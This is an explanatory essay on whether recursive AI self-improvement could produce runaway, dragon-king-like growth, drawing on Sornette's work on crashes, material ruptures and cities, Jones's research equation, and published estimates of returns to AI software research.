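# Recursive self-improvement as a dragon-king mechanism: runaway growth and its warning signs

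## What dragon-kings and recursive self-improvement are

A dragon-king is an extreme event too large to fit the statistical pattern of its smaller peers, because some special mechanism, often positive feedback, amplified it. The physicist Didier Sornette set out the concept in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) and argued that people can sometimes predict such events. Recursive self-improvement is AI contributing to the research that makes better AI, which then contributes more, though humans may still do part of the work. Some researchers expect this loop to drive AI capability upwards at a runaway pace, while others expect a moderate speed-up or one that fades. An important question is whether a runaway would show up in measurements beforehand. Sornette and his colleagues have worked on that problem since the 1990s in other systems, above all financial markets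 and materials under stress.

### Power laws, black swans and dragon-kings

Many quantities have a typical size. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman, 2005) starts with the example of human height. Most adults are near 180 centimetres tall, and the tallest man on record was less than five times as tall as the shortest. Town populations have no typical size in this sense. New York had eight million people in the 2000 census and the smallest town in America had 52, a ratio of more than 150,000.

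Quantities of this kind often have a power-law tail, meaning that the chance of an event larger than x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power. Sornette reports a tail exponent close to 1 for cities in many countries. With an exponent of 1, each tenfold increase in size divides the number of towns above that size by ten. An imaginary country with 1,000 towns of more than 10,000 people would then have about 100 with more than 100,000, ten with more than a million, and one with more than ten million. With an exponent of 2, each tenfold increase would divide the number by a hundred, and the country would probably have no city of more than a million people.

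A very large event in such a tail is rare but expected. However, if large and small events come from the same process, a destructive earthquake begins just as a harmless tremor does, and seismologists cannot tell from its beginning how large it will grow. Sornette links this view to the physicist Per Bak, whose theory of self-organised criticality describes systems that drift into a state where a small disturbance can set off a cascade of any size.

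People often confuse black swans with the extreme events in a power law, but the ideas are different. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2007) defines a black swan as an event that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, that has an extreme impact, and that people later explain as though they could have foreseen it. He advises adjusting to the existence of black swans because nobody can predict them. His definition depends on what observers know, whereas a power law describes how often events of different sizes occur. A seismologist who has fitted a power law to past earthquakes expects a huge one eventually, so its arrival is hardly a black swan in Taleb's sense. Sornette groups the two because neither provides a usable forecast of a particular event.

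He proposes that some extremes do allow one. By definition, a dragon-king is an outlier in size, arises from a distinct mechanism and is somewhat predictable.

Outlying size means that the event is larger than an extension of the smaller events' power law would predict. The "king" in the name refers to royal fortunes, which can exceed anything that the distribution of wealth among a king's subjects would suggest. Size alone is weak evidence of a dragon-king, because heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme maxima anyway. If the capital of the imaginary country had 80 million people, it would be eight times the size expected for the largest city. Each of the 1,000 towns had a 1 in 8,000 chance of growing past that size, so the chance that at least one would is about 12 per cent. A capital that large would be surprising, but would hardly require a new category of event to explain it.

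The definition of a dragon-king therefore depends largely on its distinct mechanism. "Dragon" indicates that the event is different in kind from the rest, like an animal of another species, and Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, look for amplifying mechanisms that are not fully active in the rest of the population. Paris, for example, is several times larger than the distribution of other French cities would suggest. Sornette attributes this to centuries of centralised government, which kept adding to the capital's importance but not to Lyon's.

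A dragon-king may be partly predictable. If an unusual process is at work before the event, an observer who knows the process can look for its traces. But Sornette and Ouillon also allow for dragon-kings that arrive at random times and whose scale depends only on the size of the whole system. An analyst could state the probability of such an event per decade but not its date.

Taleb lists the stock-market crash of October 1987 among his black swans, while Sornette counts it as a dragon-king, the end of a bubble whose acceleration was visible in the prices. Taleb can reply that finding the pattern afterwards is exactly the habit he warns against, so forecasts published in advance support Sornette's case much more strongly than fits to old crashes. Sornette and Ouillon also think it is dangerous in practice to treat catastrophes as pure surprises, because then no one is responsible for them.

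Sornette and Ouillon see clear evidence of dragon-kings in many systems, but they also call the field delicate, with scarce data. Sornette concedes that no single method identifies them. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), a review by other researchers, is more skeptical. It describes dragon-kings as hard to tell apart from ordinary large events and the evidence as inconclusive in several cases, including earthquakes.

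### Recursive self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, on principles he did not try to guess.

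Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises establish that the machine could make one better machine. An explosion also needs the process to repeat without the gains shrinking toward zero. If the first redesign raised capability by 10 points and each later one by half as much as the one before, the machines would keep designing better machines forever, but the total gain would never exceed 20 points.

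Later usage is broader than Good's and does not require a machine that surpasses everyone. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of such loops, applies "recursive self-improvement" to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. The term covers both an AI that modifies itself and an AI that builds a new system, whether the loop explodes, only multiplies the speed of progress, or fizzles out. Under this definition, knowing that recursive self-improvement has begun is very little help in predicting where it leads.

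Recursive self-improvement has begun in a modest form. The same paper lists cases in which researchers have used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks (2016), to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices (2022), and, more recently, to write code for new AI systems and run experiments that improve them step by step.

The loops in use or under discussion differ in what the AI improves:

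- Training methods. AI can make pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, more efficient, so that the next model arrives sooner. It can also improve pretraining so that the next model is more capable.
- Training data. An AI can generate the material it learns from. DeepMind's AlphaGo programs reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against themselves, an example that Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, uses against the objection that no system could produce one better than itself.
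- The model's own weights, the numbers that training sets. AI could develop ways to fine-tune them further.
- Agent scaffolding, also called the harness: the software around a model that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions. An AI can rewrite this without any new training.
- Chips. AI can draw up better designs for existing factories, or help to develop new manufacturing tools and processes.

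One cycle of the loop takes much longer in some of these cases than in others. An edit to the scaffolding can take effect immediately, while a new chip must be manufactured before any AI can run on it.

The loop looks stronger in AI research than in most industries because a company that had trained an automated researcher could run a great many copies of it. Training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. She also reports a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers in which 53 per cent of respondents gave at least even odds to an intelligence explosion, described as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The survey recorded expert opinion before most of the relevant data existed, so it should count for little now.

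### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether a loop leads to an explosion depends on how the growth rate changes as the quantity grows. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and initially grow at 10 per cent a year. The linear one grows by the same amount each year. The exponential one grows at a constant percentage rate, compounded continuously. The hyperbolic one grows at a percentage rate proportional to its size, so the rate doubles when the quantity doubles.

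| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Yearly growth rate of the hyperbolic quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2 | 20% |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10 | 100% |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 | 1,000% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no value | no value |

Halfway through, the hyperbolic quantity is only about a fifth larger than the exponential one, a gap that noisy data could easily hide. Nearly all of the difference arises in the last two years. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, call hyperbolic growth deceptive because, in their plot, it rises more slowly than the exponential for most of the period and overtakes it only near the end.

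The missing value at year 10 is a finite-time singularity, a point at which the quantity in a model becomes infinite at a finite date. Sornette and Cauwels illustrate this with a population whose growth rate starts at 2 per cent a year and doubles each time the population doubles. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, infinitely many doublings fit into twice the first doubling time, and the population becomes infinite after 69.3 years.

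*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a 1985 example in which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff applied the same arithmetic to AI. If AI supplies the labour that keeps computers getting faster, each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the digital researchers, who then need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the series ends in a singularity after four years.

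Populations run out of food and chips run into physical limits, so the growth law must stop holding some time before the date at which the model becomes infinite. Sornette and Cauwels find this useful because a growth law that cannot continue is a sign that a change is coming. Some forms of super-exponential growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising, have no singularity. They eventually exceed any exponential but remain finite at every date.

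### Where the two ideas meet

Positive feedback connects dragon-kings with self-improving AI, but Sornette uses the term more narrowly than most people who write about AI. He and Cauwels reserve it for cases in which growth raises the percentage growth rate, as when a rising share price attracts buyers who push it up faster still. They exclude compound interest, which many would call a feedback loop because the money grows in proportion to itself, since growth at a constant percentage rate contains nothing that would bring it to an end. AI that helped researchers just enough to offset the increasing difficulty of their problems would be the same kind of loop as compound interest. Recursive self-improvement therefore places AI among the systems Sornette studies only if it makes the percentage growth rate climb.

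If recursive self-improvement produces runaway growth, that growth shares its mathematics with financial bubbles. In *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets*, Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010) derive hyperbolic growth from a population whose growth rate rises with its size. Their equation has the same form as one now common in models of AI progress. They treat faster-than-exponential price rises, overlaid with accelerating oscillations, as "the main diagnostic of bubbles", and the end of the acceleration as the most likely time for a crash. Sornette and Ouillon note similar acceleration before materials rupture and before some earthquakes.

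Applying the dragon-king idea to AI is not straightforward, for two reasons. First, growth can accelerate because of outside inputs, and AI has had rapidly growing budgets and supplies of chips, so acceleration alone does not show that a self-improvement loop is the cause. Second, the dragon-king in a market is the crash that follows the acceleration, whereas with AI people worry mainly about the acceleration itself.

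Someone assessing whether recursive self-improvement is a dragon-king mechanism would have to settle five questions, roughly in this order:

1. Is the mechanism of the right kind? Better AI must raise the rate of progress by more than the growing difficulty of research lowers it.
2. Does it blow up? The loop could end in a singularity on paper, accelerate without one, or level off.
3. Do the data show it? Measurements of AI capability would have to favour a rising growth rate over a constant one, and the rise would have to come from AI's own contribution.
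4. Would it give warning? A signal is useful only if it is reliable and leaves time to act.
5. Does the label fit? A dragon-king stands out from a population of smaller events, and it is not obvious what the smaller siblings of an AI takeoff would be.

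## How positive feedback produces dragon-kings in measured systems

Sornette's 2009 paper on dragon-kings gives six examples: crashes in financial markets, the final rupture of stressed materials, the city of Paris, bursts in simulated turbulence, epileptic seizures and large earthquakes. The evidence is stronger for some than for others. Laboratories can reproduce the rupture of a material at will, but Sornette and Ouillon concluded in 2012 that nobody had irrefutable evidence of dragon-kings among earthquakes. Markets, materials and cities make good comparisons for AI because each has many smaller events, at least one event that stands apart from them, and a possible cause of that event's size.

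### Falls in financial markets

A drawdown is the total fall in a price from a peak to the next low, however many days it takes. A crash is compared with the smaller drawdowns in the same market. Sornette prefers drawdowns to daily price changes because daily figures split a crash into smaller losses, which hides its size. Suppose a market falls by 10 per cent on each of three consecutive days. Such a day happens about once in 1,000 trading days, or once every four years. If the days were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and would happen about once in four million years. Yet many markets have fallen that far in recent decades, so the daily losses in a crash are probably not independent.

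Johansen and Sornette, in *Large Stock Market Price Drawdowns Are Outliers*, examined stock indices, currencies, gold and 29 large American companies. About 98 per cent of drawdowns closely fitted an exponential curve or a version of it with a slightly fatter tail. In the main American indices, falls larger than about 10 per cent were much more common than the curve predicted. Among the companies, runs of gains or losses beyond 10 standard deviations were about ten times as common as expected, and those beyond 20 were more than 10,000 times as common. The Dow Jones index had its largest drawdown of the twentieth century in the crash of October 1987, when it fell 30.7 per cent in four days.

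Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that the wrong choice of curve could produce the same result. They therefore ran a test that needs no curve. They shuffled each market's daily returns 1,000 times, which keeps every daily gain and loss but destroys any link between one day and the next. The real indices, currencies and gold had more large drawdowns than the shuffled versions, mostly at a confidence level of about 99 per cent. The main Paris index was an exception, with no outliers. Individual companies gave weaker results, with only six of 25 above 98 per cent.

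Shuffling also breaks up the spells of high volatility that are normal in markets, so this test cannot show that panic selling linked the days. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, reduced the problem by dividing each fall by the previous day's volatility. They still found outliers in eight of eleven stock-index futures contracts, using intraday price movements from 2005 to 2011.

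Sornette proposes imitation as the amplifier. Investors who lack information copy one another, and falling prices lead to more selling, some of it by automatic rules. Sornette argues in *Critical Market Crashes* that imitation grows over months or years while prices rise, until the market is as unstable as a ruler balanced upright on a finger. Almost any disturbance will then cause a crash, which would explain why researchers have never agreed on what set off the crash of 1987. Some blamed computers programmed to sell after losses, but markets without such programs crashed too.

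However, some outliers do not come from a build-up of this kind. Wheatley and Sornette found that the largest outlier for five European indices was the fall on 7 July 2005, the day of the London bombings. The largest on the American indices was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to an instability within trading itself. Both kinds of event pass the same statistical test, so passing it does not prove that feedback caused the outlier.

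### Cracks in materials under stress

A material under load gives off small bursts of sound as microscopic cracks form in it. The energies of these bursts follow a power law. In Sornette's example, experiments on composite materials under constant stress, the power law kept roughly the same form until the sample broke. Sornette and Ouillon put the energy of the final rupture orders of magnitude above that of the largest earlier crack, though Sornette's plot only indicates it with an arrow and gives no exact ratio.

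In this case, damage amplifies itself because each crack weakens the material and leaves the intact part to carry the load. Sornette and Ouillon describe two ways this led to a final rupture in experiments on rock. Small cracks can form at an accelerating rate, heading for a finite-time singularity, and merge into a large crack. Or a single crack can grow past a threshold size, beyond which little in the rock can stop it.

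Positive feedback does not always produce a dragon-king. In one numerical model of rock, samples with low internal friction deformed gradually. Anomalously large events appeared only when the modeller raised the friction enough to make the rock brittle.

Rock fracture is the strongest of the three cases because researchers can break as many samples as they like. According to a review that Sornette and Ouillon summarise, nearly all laboratory tests on rock end in an extreme event as large as the sample. Each sample has only one such event, whereas a market continues trading after a crash.

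### Capital cities

A capital's peers are the other cities in its country. Their sizes follow a power law, probably because of proportional growth, in which places of every size grow or shrink by random percentages. Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, fitted power laws to city sizes in 13 countries and to the sizes of urban areas, including suburbs, in six.

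The French sample was the 37 largest urban areas. Under the fitted distribution, the largest of 37 would typically have about 2.6 million people, but Paris had 10.1 million, about four times as many. The largest of the 194 cities in the British sample would typically have about 1.7 million people, but London had 7.6 million.

These gaps depend on where each city's boundary is drawn. Paris stands out clearly only when its suburbs are included. London is an outlier among British cities but not among British urban areas, because including suburbs enlarges the other large cities much more than it enlarges London. The amplifier is also harder to establish than in the other two cases, because historians cannot test whether Paris would have stayed small under a weaker central government.

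### When feedback produces system-wide events

Feedback operates constantly in many systems and usually produces ordinary events. Sornette uses a phase diagram, a map of how a system behaves under different conditions, to describe when dragon-kings appear. The diagram applies to systems with many elements that slowly build up stress, release it suddenly at a threshold and pass some of it to their neighbours. Faults in the Earth's crust and neurons in the brain behave roughly like this.

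The diagram's axes are coupling strength, which is how hard a release in one element pushes the others, and heterogeneity, which is how much the elements differ. When coupling is weak or the elements are very different, a release spreads until it meets elements that are far from their thresholds. This may happen early or late, and the cascade sizes follow a power law. When coupling is strong and the elements are similar, releases gradually synchronize the elements, so many approach their thresholds together and a single release can set off the whole system. These events are larger than the power law for the smaller cascades would predict, and they tend to recur at regular intervals.

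In a simple model, blocks joined by springs are dragged across a rough surface, and the size of an event is the number of blocks that slip at once. Stiffer springs strengthen the coupling between blocks and make the events larger. When the springs are very stiff, all the blocks sometimes slip at once, and these events lie clearly above the power law that the other events follow.

Osorio, Sornette and colleagues tested the effect of coupling in rats with a drug that causes seizures by increasing the excitation neurons pass to one another. In nine rats on low doses, seizure energies followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest doses they could tolerate, most seizures still followed one, but there was also an excess of very large seizures, which came at fairly regular intervals. This is better evidence of a mechanism than any list of past crashes, because the experimenters changed the coupling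 and the outliers appeared. They did not vary how much the neurons differed, so the evidence for the heterogeneity axis comes from models.

Sornette and Ouillon describe work on brain tissue in which the sizes of firing cascades follow a power law when excitation and inhibition are balanced. Even a slight reduction in inhibition produced a separate class of very large cascades, while a slight reduction in excitation made large cascades much rarer than the power law predicts. The phase diagram is only qualitative and has no scale, so it can't show whether to expect dragon-kings from the coupling measured in a new system.

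### Testing whether the largest event is an outlier

When researchers can't run experiments, they have to rely on the sizes of past events. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024), a review of dragon-kings in seismology, describes outlier tests as the main way to detect them. The null hypothesis is that all the events, including the largest, come from the same distribution, usually one with a power-law tail. Researchers then estimate how often chance alone would make the largest events stand out as much as they do.

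Pisarenko and Sornette's "DK-test" ranks events from largest to smallest and compares the gaps between the logarithms of their sizes, so each gap reflects the ratio between two neighboring events. Under the null hypothesis, the gap below the largest event is on average twice the gap below the second largest and three times the gap below the third. Multiplying each gap by its rank therefore gives weighted gaps with the same expected size. When only the largest event is a suspected dragon-king, the test statistic T is its weighted gap divided by the average weighted gap of the other events.

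For example, an imaginary industry has had six accidents that each cost more than $1 million. The table gives each cost as the number of doublings above $1 million, so $8 million is three doublings.

| Rank | Cost ($ million) | Doublings above threshold | Gap to the next (or to the threshold) | Gap × rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
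| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The weighted gaps of the five smaller accidents average 2.4, so T is 6 ÷ 2.4 = 2.5. The p-value is the chance of a T at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. With one suspect among n events, it works out as

p = (1 + T/(n − 1))^−(n − 1)

which in this case is 1.5^−5, or about 0.13. Pisarenko and Sornette look for a p-value below 0.10, so an accident 64 times as costly as the next one would not count as a dragon-king. Five smaller accidents are too few to rule out a very heavy tail. If there had been 23 of them with the same average weighted gap, p would have been 0.09 and the accident would just have qualified.

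But more data is not always better, because multiplying by rank also magnifies small irregularities among the smaller events. Pisarenko and Sornette therefore suggest using only the largest 20 to 30 events. Their cut-off of 0.10 is also lenient, since it would flag about one ordinary country in ten. In their main analysis of cities in 13 countries, the DK-test flagged two, Britain and Russia, which could be due to luck alone.

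The result can also depend on where the analyst starts the tail. Pisarenko and Sornette found no dragon-kings among the 39 largest urban areas in the United States. When they kept only the top 14 and tested the three largest, New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, all three qualified as dragon-kings. They suggest defining a dragon-king relative to a stated number of the events below it, which makes the claim precise but means that the same city can qualify in one comparison and not in another.

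Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, made this objection about financial crashes. When they fitted a curve to all 1,543 drawdowns in their Nasdaq data, as Johansen and Sornette had done, nearly all of the largest 10 per cent looked like outliers. Even the worst crashes fell within the expected range when they fitted the same type of curve only to the drawdowns between the top 10 per cent and the top 1 per cent. They concluded that "dragon kings are a model dependent feature" and that a distribution with a heavier tail was enough to describe the data.

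Sornette and Ouillon reply that the two fits show two regimes, and that a different mechanism must produce the upper one. But a single process can also produce a distribution that bends. And if the upper regime contains a tenth of all drawdowns, it includes about 150 besides the great crashes, so the crashes are not unique. Johansen and Sornette's shuffling test is a better reply because it does not depend on a fitted curve, although they did choose the threshold for large falls by looking for the break in the data.

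Outlier tests can give too many false alarms when their null hypothesis is wrong. Wheatley and Sornette simulated samples of 30 events without outliers and applied tests designed to give false alarms 10 per cent of the time. When the true distribution had a fatter tail than the tests assumed, the false alarm rate could rise to between 30 and 50 per cent, and a standard check missed the wrong assumption in about half of the samples. They recommend repeating the test while removing the smallest events one at a time, and accepting an outlier only if consecutive tests keep detecting it, at least five in a row for a sample of 50.

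Tests for dragon-kings can also mislead because people usually choose events that already look unusual. With a tail exponent of 1, the largest event is at least ten times the size of the second largest in one sample out of ten, so anyone who searches enough data sets will find large gaps. One group claimed that the 2004 earthquake at Parkfield, California, was a dragon-king. Its magnitude was 5.95, whereas the power law gave 5.65 for the largest earthquake. Sornette and Ouillon call this claim highly controversial, as the earthquake released only about twice the expected energy. They also warn against adding ancient floods to a 42-year record, because the largest flood in a thousand years will naturally be much larger than those of a few decades.

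Outliers can also hide one another, which statisticians call masking. An earlier study concluded that the one-day crash of 19 October 1987 was not an outlier, because the next largest fall, in October 1989, was nearly as large after adjustment for volatility. Wheatley and Sornette tested the six largest falls together and found that they stood out, with a p-value of 0.04. The joint test avoids masking, but the researchers chose to test six falls after looking at a plot of the same data, so the p-value is probably too low.

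These disputes affect estimates of earthquake hazard. Some seismologists believed that each fault has a "characteristic" largest earthquake, an idea that Sornette and Ouillon treat as equivalent to a dragon-king. Hazard calculations for the Tohoku region of Japan relied on this idea and made a magnitude 9 earthquake look essentially impossible there, but one struck in March 2011.

### A checklist for AI research

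Outlier tests are too fragile to identify a dragon-king mechanism without evidence of how the amplification works. The better-supported cases suggest four conditions to check in a new system.

1. Feedback. Each step must make the next one larger or faster, as cracks do in a loaded material, and an outside shock must not explain the result. AI research plausibly meets the first part, if AI's help is strong enough. Rising budgets make the second part harder to establish.

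2. Strong coupling between similar elements. AI research may well meet this condition. A few companies train similar models on similar chips, and a method that works in one place can spread quickly to the others. If automated researchers do much of the work, thousands of them may be copies of one model, which is about as similar as elements can be. On the other hand, secrecy between companies weakens the coupling, and so does a shortage of computing power that prevents them from using a new method at once. Nobody has measured where the balance lies.

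3. A build-up towards instability. In the rat experiment the dose moved the brain towards very large seizures, and in markets Sornette thinks that growing imitation does the same. His group's forecasting methods depend on detecting such a build-up. In AI, the obvious candidate is the share of research that AI can do by itself, which could rise smoothly until progress no longer waits for people. This is plausible, but no experiment has shown that there is a critical share or what it would be.

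4. A population of peers. Researchers need a few dozen smaller events, measured in the same units, before they can say that one is too large. AI research does not clearly meet this condition, because there is no agreed way to count its advances or to compare them with a takeoff.

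## Writing the self-improvement loop as a growth equation

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation to explain economic growth, but it can also describe any technology that researchers improve. The equation is the starting point for most attempts to weigh AI's help with research against the growing difficulty of research.

### Jones's research equation

The equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

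where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The left-hand side is the amount of progress per year.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplication of effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress per year. In practice they make less, because some repeat each other's work and all spend time coordinating. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress per year by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

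The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ L^λ / A^β

With β = 0.4 and a constant number of researchers, each doubling of the technology divides the growth rate by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicate text from training data collected on the web, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

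A fixed number of researchers therefore makes progress at a falling percentage rate. Suppose the growth rate starts at 1 per year, which would multiply A by 2.72 over a year if it stayed constant. With β = 0.4, a tenfold gain takes 3.8 years, but a thousandfold gain takes 37. Yet technology has grown exponentially for a long time. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Jones explained this by saying that better technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially too, which supplied more researchers.

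### Letting AI supply the labour

AI could take the place of population growth in this argument. If AI can do all the work of a human researcher, the size of the research workforce depends on how much AI the available computers can run:

L = C·A

Here C is the computing power, or compute, that runs the automated researchers. A is now the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much research work each unit of compute provides. The model holds C constant because expanding the supply of chips is slow, so any acceleration has to come from software. Substituting C·A for L in Jones's equation gives

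dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ and C are constants, this has the form dA/dt = kA^p, with k = δC^λ and growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ exceeds β and exponential if the two are equal. If β is larger, efficiency keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls.

For example, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4 give p = 1.1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the automated workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.41, while the harder problems divide it by 1.32. The growth rate therefore rises by about 7 per cent with each doubling. If efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year, the solution is

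A(t) = (1 − 0.1t)^(−10)

After ten years the bracket reaches zero and A becomes infinite. In general, the blow-up date is 1 divided by the product of p − 1 and the initial growth rate. The table compares this loop with a plain exponential and with the same loop with the values of λ and β swapped.

| Gain in efficiency | Hyperbolic (p = 1.1) | Exponential (p = 1) | Slowing (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
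| 10 times | 2.1 years | 2.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 years | 6.9 years | 10.0 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 7.5 years | 13.8 years | 29.8 years |
| Infinite | 10 years | never | never |

All three loops reach a tenfold gain within about half a year of one another. Even the slowing loop produces a thousandfold gain in ten years, so a loop that does not meet the condition for an explosion can still bring rapid progress. The blow-up date is very sensitive to the exponents. If β were 0.45 instead of 0.4, the date would move from 10 years to 20.

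### Returns to research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express the same condition using r, the number of times AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's notation, r is λ/β (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*), so r is above 1 when λ is above β. In the worked example, r is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25.

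Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with an automated researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If every later doubling also takes 50 per cent more papers than the last, the doublings keep getting shorter, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. But if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. At the threshold, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

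The value of r determines whether the model blows up but not how soon. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, r would still be 1.25, but p would be 1.2 and the blow-up would come after five years instead of ten. The notation can be confusing because *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the growth exponent, which is written p here.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

Because A is efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which can happen without the AI becoming any smarter. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world. Tadepalli similarly objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

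Eth and Davidson deal with this by converting capability into efficiency. They count a capability improvement as a doubling of software if it raises research output as much as running twice as many copies would. This keeps the equation simple, but it requires estimating how many more researchers would match a given improvement in their quality, and there is little evidence to base that estimate on.

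*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests treating the efficiency model as a lower bound, because AI could also work on increasing its own intelligence and would presumably do so whenever that helped more. The lower bound holds only if AI can already do every part of the research. Tadepalli drops that assumption and separates efficiency from capability, defined as the share of research tasks that AI can do. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while improving only capability spreads the same compute over more tasks without increasing the total amount of AI labour.

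### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the past, when people did nearly all of the work. If research inputs and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of inputs. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year on large problems and growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of programmers, which gives an r of 4. They advise particular caution with this figure.

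They give more weight to an analysis of image recognition by the research group Epoch AI, which had a central estimate of 1.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The table lists the main published estimates for AI software. The figures for Ho and Whitfill come from Tadepalli.

| Source | Central estimate | Range | Basis |
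|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | none | 1–4 | Several fields, with an allowance for capability gains |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Image recognition, with several adjustments |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Image recognition |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the compute needed to run language models |

The ranges are not directly comparable because some are statistical intervals and others reflect the researchers' judgement. All but one have a lower end at or below 1.

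Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, show how much such an estimate can depend on judgement. They start from Epoch AI's 1.4 and double it, because more efficient training also allows more capable models. They then raise it to 4 to include improvements after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures. The adjustments nearly triple the estimate and then cut it by 70 per cent, so the result is closer to an informed guess than to a measurement.

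Even if 1.2 is correct, the loop's growth would be close to exponential. With Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, p is about 1.05 at the start and each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before.

Tadepalli's estimate of r, 1.07, is the newest, from October 2026. It divides efficiency growth of 0.92 per year by growth of 0.86 per year in the staff of leading AI companies. These are continuous rates, equivalent to multiplying efficiency by 2.5 and staff by 2.4 each year. The efficiency figure combines four measures that disagree widely. One is the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, which has fallen about 3.2-fold a year after allowing for better hardware. Using that measure alone would give an r of 1.36.

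At the other extreme, one study retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. It attributed most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefits grow with the scale of training. The remaining gains came to only 9 per cent a year, which would give an r of about 0.1. This low figure matters because the self-improvement loop holds compute fixed, so gains that depend on ever larger training runs might stop.

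Prices can't settle the value of r. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, cite a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of reaching fixed benchmark scores. That would put r near 3, but they note that prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers.

Tadepalli calculates a separate return for capability, which must also exceed 1, using growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The central estimate is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency looks like the tighter constraint. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of simulations that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and the ranges are partly a matter of choice.

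The measures of research input are weak too. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the work on image recognition that inspired the "residual connections" language models rely on. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out academic research. If academic research has grown more slowly than company staff, so has total input, and the true r is higher than the estimates.

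### Diminishing returns

In 2024 the philosopher David Thorstad objected that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and Genewein and colleagues repeat the objection. Diminishing returns are one reason to doubt that AI research could sustain such growth.

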